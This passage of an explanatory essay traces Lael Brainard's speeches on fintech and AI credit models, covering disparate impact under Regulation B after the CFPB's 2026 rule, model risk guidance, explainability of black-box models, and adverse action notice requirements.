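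*Predictably Unequal?*, by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and colleagues (2022), is the best-known study of this problem. It used more than nine million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013 to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. It compared logistic regression with a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees. Both used ordinary mortgage data such as income, credit score and loan size.

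The random forest predicted default more accurately, but it was less likely to lower the estimated risk of Black and Hispanic borrowers than that of white and Asian borrowers. In a simulated market, it slightly increased approvals and slightly narrowed the gaps in approval between groups, but widened the gaps in interest rates. The effect came mostly from the model's ability to fit more complex patterns rather than from inferring borrowers' race from other variables, so removing proxies for race would not have solved the problem.

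Those mortgages are now more than a decade old, and the study did not test alternative data. Zhao and Cochran's newer comparison is more favorable to machine learning, which raised approvals slightly more for lower-income borrowers than for others. But they simulated approvals, and the mortgage study also found a slight improvement on that measure. Income is also a poor proxy for race.

### Disparate impact after July 2026

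When Brainard gave her warnings, federal rules recognized both kinds of discrimination she had named in 2015. The Fed had written the rule on disparate impact in 1977, when it still made the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It stated in Regulation B that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB took over the regulation in 2011 and kept the test.

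The CFPB has now removed the disparate impact test from Regulation B, concluding in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that the act does not authorize disparate impact claims. The effective date is 21 July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's copy of the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*. Under the CFPB's revised *Comment for 1002.6*, the act covers neutral criteria only if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics.

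The CFPB relied mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Fair Housing Act also makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court treated that reference to results as central when it accepted disparate impact claims under that law in 2015. The credit act has no such phrase. In 1977 the Fed had relied on congressional reports, including one that said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices.

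Opponents replied that Congress had taken "on the basis of" from a Supreme Court decision on disparate impact in employment. The section of the Fair Housing Act that covers home lending also lacks any wording about effects, yet the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under it, which makes it the most awkward precedent for the CFPB. The CFPB explained this partly by pointing to the section's exemption for appraisers, which has no equivalent in the credit act. The argument is reasonable, but a court could easily disagree. The Ninth Circuit appeals court accepted disparate impact claims under the credit act in 1982, and two other appeals courts have assumed without deciding that they are available.

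Opponents also argued that disparate impact matters especially for AI-driven credit models because intent is so difficult to prove. The CFPB answered that disparate-impact liability could burden developers, hold back models that expand credit, and push lenders to consider race in order to balance their results. It expected lenders to spend less on testing their models and perhaps try more data sources. It also accepted that some consumers might be refused credit or pay more, but it did not quantify the harm.

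The rule is in force but is being challenged in court. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations sued in federal court on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The CFPB acknowledged that courts have the final say on what the act means.

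States can still act under their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. Lenders are contesting state action as well. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association has asked a federal court to strike down the rule, arguing that it forces lenders toward race-conscious choices.

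The consumer laws still generally apply to nonbank fintech firms, as Brainard said in 2016, but federal regulators now read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act much more narrowly. If the lender in the college example made personal or small-business loans, the CFPB would no longer treat the lender's rule as a violation of the Act unless the lender had meant to favor or exclude people because of a protected characteristic. Those two kinds of loans made up most of the online lending that Brainard described in 2015. If the lender made mortgages, an applicant from group B could still bring a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act.

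## Opaque scores, machine learning and the later AI speeches

An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal, under whichever law, first has to find out what the lender's software measured. In December 2016 Brainard said that alternative credit scores could make this hard. People generally have some sense of how their behavior affects a traditional score. With some of the newer systems, she said, three things might not be readily apparent to consumers, "or even to regulators":

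1. what specific information the score uses;
2. how that information affects a person's chance of getting a loan, or its price;
3. what the person could do differently to get better terms.

A list of the data used would settle the first point, and the weights in the formula would settle the second. The third also depends on the kind of data. An applicant can pay down high card balances but can't change which college they attended, so a lender could publish its whole formula and still leave a refused applicant with no way to change the result.

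Brainard did not say why this information might be hidden. A firm may know how its score works and refuse to tell, or the score may be too complicated for anyone to explain easily. Regulators can overcome secrecy by demanding the formula, but this helps much less with an inscrutable model, because an examiner learns little from reading the millions of numbers in a neural network. The 2016 passage covers both cases without distinguishing them, though it fits secrecy better, since a firm normally knows what information it collects.

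Keeping a score's formula secret is partly defensible. If applicants learn that a score rewards certain social media habits, they can adopt those habits without becoming more likely to repay, and the score stops predicting repayment. This argument is weaker for card balances, because a borrower who pays them down to raise a score does owe less. Traditional scores are partly secret too, since FICO does not publish its full formula.

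### Machine learning enters with the advice apps

Brainard first used the terms "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" in a speech on 16 November 2017. The speech was mainly about apps that help people budget, save and choose financial products, and she compared these apps to an autopilot.

Brainard explained why even a small developer could build an app that used machine learning. Large internet companies had released many of their machine learning tools as open-source software. Cloud computing providers had turned these into ready-made models, so developers did not have to find training data and build their own. Data aggregators were also beginning to sell finished features. Brainard listed creditworthiness predictions among them, along with savings targets and overdraft alerts. She did not discuss the predictions further, but they matter for opacity because a developer who buys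 them may not know how they work.

She was more interested in predictions made for the customer's benefit. Unlike a credit score, which estimates the lender's risk, an app could estimate how a borrower will fare with a product. Her example was the store card that charges no interest during a promotion but can charge interest for the whole period if any balance remains at the end. Only a small minority of customers incur this charge, and they typically have very low credit scores. Overdraft fees are similarly concentrated. Among customers who opted in to overdraft services, 8 percent paid 75 percent of the fees. An app could warn the people most at risk, but a lender could use the same prediction to sell to them.

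Who pays an app may affect whether it gives the warning. Citing press reports, Brainard said that apps could earn $100 to $700 for each customer who took a credit card they recommended. An app might list a card first because the issuer had paid for the position, or leave a card out because the app earned no fee from it. Disclosure of these payments varied widely. She thought it had improved but was "still a work in progress", and suggested that apps label paid results, as search engines do. She also asked how an app would separate advice from advertising once people received both by text message or voice.

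Brainard also wanted consumers to have control over their data. She thought they should know which firms hold their data and why, and be able to stop the collection and have stored data deleted. They also needed to know who would pay if something went wrong. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, a customer who gives someone access to an account and authority to make transfers is liable even for transfers that exceed that authority, until the customer notifies the bank. Companies and lawyers disagreed about how this applied to data aggregators.

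Better disclosure could address much of this, since the firms knew their own fees and data practices. Brainard did not develop a fair lending argument in the speech. For instance, she did not ask whether apps might steer Black and white customers with the same finances toward different loans.

### What the AI speeches kept

Brainard later gave two speeches about AI itself. She delivered *What Are We Learning about Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services?* (Brainard, 2018) at a conference in Philadelphia on 13 November 2018, and she opened a Fed symposium for academics on 12 January 2021. She repeated much of what she had said in December 2016, though some of it in only one of the two speeches.

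| Idea | December 2016 | November 2018 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from existing rules | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Avoid pushing innovation outside regulated banks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oversee the vendors that banks use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Let borrowers know how to improve their chances | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital redlining | Yes | No | Yes |

In 2018 Brainard called existing rules and supervision "a good place to start" and warned against driving innovation toward "less regulated and more opaque spaces". A footnote to the warning cites her April 2017 speech, although she had made the same point in December 2016. By 2021 she was asking whether banks needed more clarity about existing rules and supervision.

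In 2016 community bankers told the Fed that they struggled to vet vendors much larger than their own banks. In 2018 Brainard expected the vast majority of banks the Fed supervised to depend on outside firms for AI, and thought the Fed's vendor guidance would probably cover credit evaluation tools.

Brainard also connected the borrower's need for information to the law on adverse action notices. In 2018 she said these notices give people "actionable information to improve their credit standing", which an opaque model makes harder to provide. In 2021 she added that an explanation can alert people to an error in their data.

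The footnotes support only part of this connection. The 2018 speech cites the speeches of December 2016, April 2017 and November 2017. It cites the November 2017 speech three times, including once for the spread of open-source tools and once, oddly, in a note on fair lending laws. The sentence with that note also mentions other consumer protection risks, which are probably the reason for the citation. It cites the December 2016 speech only in the last note, on how existing laws apply to new technology, and not for the passage on opaque scores. The 2021 speech cites only the November 2018 speech.

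The link between the 2016 and 2021 speeches therefore rests on their wording. In 2016 Brainard feared that some fintech products might end up "exacerbating rather than ameliorating financial access inequities". In 2021 she said that AI models might "amplify rather than ameliorate racial gaps in access to credit". The wording is similar enough that someone probably had the older text in mind, but nothing in the notes proves it.

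Between 2016 and 2021, the claim about digital redlining changed more than the wording. The 2016 sentence concerned products that firms might sell at high cost or withhold, and the speech did not mention race except through the allusion in "redlining." By 2021 the concern was that a model and its training data could produce digital redlining unintentionally, through "opaque and complex data interactions."

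### Bias that a model learns

In 2018 Brainard defined machine learning, stressing that programmers impose much less structure on the data than when they write the rules in advance. This raised a risk of discrimination that she had not discussed in 2016, when she worried about the data a lender put into its formula, such as education. She pointed out that a model can also learn bias from the examples used to train it. A large employer had trained a hiring tool on the résumés of its past software developers, most of them men. The tool became biased against women and, by her account, excluded graduates of two women's colleges. The employer abandoned it.

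The equivalent in lending is a model trained to predict which applicants loan officers approved. It will reproduce their prejudices along with their good judgment. A model trained to predict repayment avoids this particular problem.

Her 2021 speech described a health care model whose developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. The model used patients' past medical spending to estimate how much care they would need. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the model rated Black patients as healthier. A lender could make a similar mistake if it trained a model to find profitable customers, since the most profitable may be those who pay the most fees.

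Like Evans, Brainard warned that variables can combine to act as a proxy for race. She gave the example of an online advertising platform that had added safeguards under a legal settlement to stop credit ads from excluding people by race or sex. Researchers found that the platform's algorithms could still exclude people on those grounds.

### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

In 2018 Brainard said outright that a score might be hard to understand as well as secret. With some algorithms, she said, it was possible that "no one, including the algorithm's creators" could easily explain a result. In 2021 she said this was because an algorithm, rather than a person, works out the form of the model, and because the algorithm can use complex interactions between variables that people would probably not find on their own.

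She then distinguished two ways to explain a model. Developers can see how much weight an interpretable model gives each item, as they can with a traditional score. They can only test a black box from outside, by varying the inputs, watching how the outputs change, and inferring what mattered. Brainard warned that such after-the-fact explanations may not always be accurate.

Testing one input at a time can give the wrong explanation for a refusal. Suppose a model approves only people with an income of at least $40,000 and savings of at least $5,000, and it refuses someone with an income of $30,000 and savings of $1,000. If a tester raises only the income or only the savings, the model still refuses, so the tester may conclude that neither mattered, when both did. Better methods change several inputs together, but they can't try every combination, since 100 yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰.

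The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Brainard cited in two notes, argued that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. Brainard did not go that far. She said the right explanation depends on who needs it and what the model does. A mathematical account might satisfy a developer but be useless to a compliance officer. A bank could also tolerate more opacity in a model that only checks another model's results than in one that triggers decisions automatically. She did not specify when a bank could rely on an after-the-fact explanation and when it would need an interpretable model.

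The answer depends partly on how much less accurate an interpretable model is. In Zhao and Cochran's comparison, machine learning raised simulated approvals by 2.5 percentage points. If only a black box can achieve that gain, a strict rule on explanations will keep some reliable borrowers from getting loans, but lenders have little reason to use a black box if an interpretable model does as well.

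### From SR 11-7 to the 2026 guidance

The main supervisory tool Brainard named in 2018 was SR 11-7, the Fed's 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the harm a bank can suffer from relying on a faulty or misused model. The guidance called for "effective challenge", a critical review of a model by qualified people who did not build it. If the reviewers could not fully evaluate the model, the bank might still use it with more caution or with outside controls, such as a circuit breaker that stops it when something goes wrong.

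The guidance therefore allowed some opacity. Consumer lending allows less, because a bank must tell applicants why it refused them a loan, and a circuit breaker can limit the bank's losses but doesn't provide those reasons. Brainard said that complying with the notice rules "implies finding a way to explain AI decisions".

In January 2021 Brainard announced that the banking agencies were working on a possible joint request for information about AI, which they issued that March. The agencies asked how financial institutions used and controlled AI, what difficulties they had, and whether clearer rules would help, according to regreport.info's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021). The law firm Troutman (2021) noted that the request listed unlawful discrimination among the risks. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, in the trade publication Risk.net,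 reported that some banks feared new rules that would hold back hard-to-explain models, including those for credit decisions.

The agencies revised the guidance five years later and loosened it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April, replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on legal violations or unsafe practices. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks, including the community banks whose trouble with vendors Brainard had described, generally fall outside it.

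The 2026 guidance keeps "effective challenge" and tells banks to validate vendors' models even when they cannot see the code. It is less strict about explanation than SR 11-7, whose instruction to consider a model's "design, theory, and logic" Brainard had quoted in a 2021 footnote. It still calls for an assessment of design, but says that for some models, using interpretability measures or comparing them with other models may be more practical than evaluating their theory. That gives banks more room to rely on the after-the-fact methods whose accuracy she had questioned.

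The guidance covers ordinary machine learning credit scores but not generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The OCC (2026) addressed these mainly in a November framework for its examiners, which calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, and covers credit decisions among other uses. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged, creates no new expectations for banks, and acknowledges that opacity may make an outcome harder to explain.

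Better Markets, a group that favors stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework did not address AI models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reported that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Lenders must already give applicants reasons, so the audits would change more than the guarantee, unless examiners are failing to enforce that requirement.

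The agencies also planned another request for information, on generative and agentic AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

### The reasons a lender still owes

The CFPB had for a time explained how the notice rules apply to complex models. The CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal even when they use complex algorithms. The CFPB (2023) then said that lenders could not pick reasons from its sample checklist when none of them matched the real one.

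Both positions have lost their official backing. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). *Federal Regulatory Developments*, from the law firm WBK, describes the withdrawal of several guidance documents on AI-based refusals. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counted 67 withdrawn documents in all and explained how lawyers could still use them in court.

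Lenders must still give reasons for adverse credit decisions because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require them to. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender that gives applicants lower scores for having older cars can list "age of automobile" as a reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repayment.

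So a notice can be lawful and still fall short of what Brainard wanted. It lists the main factors in the decision, but not necessarily how much each one mattered or what would have changed the outcome. A lender that cannot identify the main factors cannot comply just by sending a notice, because the reasons have to be true of that applicant. When the lender uses a black-box model, the accuracy of an after-the-fact explanation is therefore a legal question as well as a technical one.

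Applicants' rights also vary with the source of the data. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on a November warning from Fed governor Michael Barr, gives the example of rental history, which is covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act's disclosure rules if it comes in a credit report but not if the lender gathers it directly.

Colorado will soon require more. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), from 1 January 2027 banks there will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Applicants in Colorado should then be able to find out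 what information a model used, though a complete list may still not tell them which item to change.
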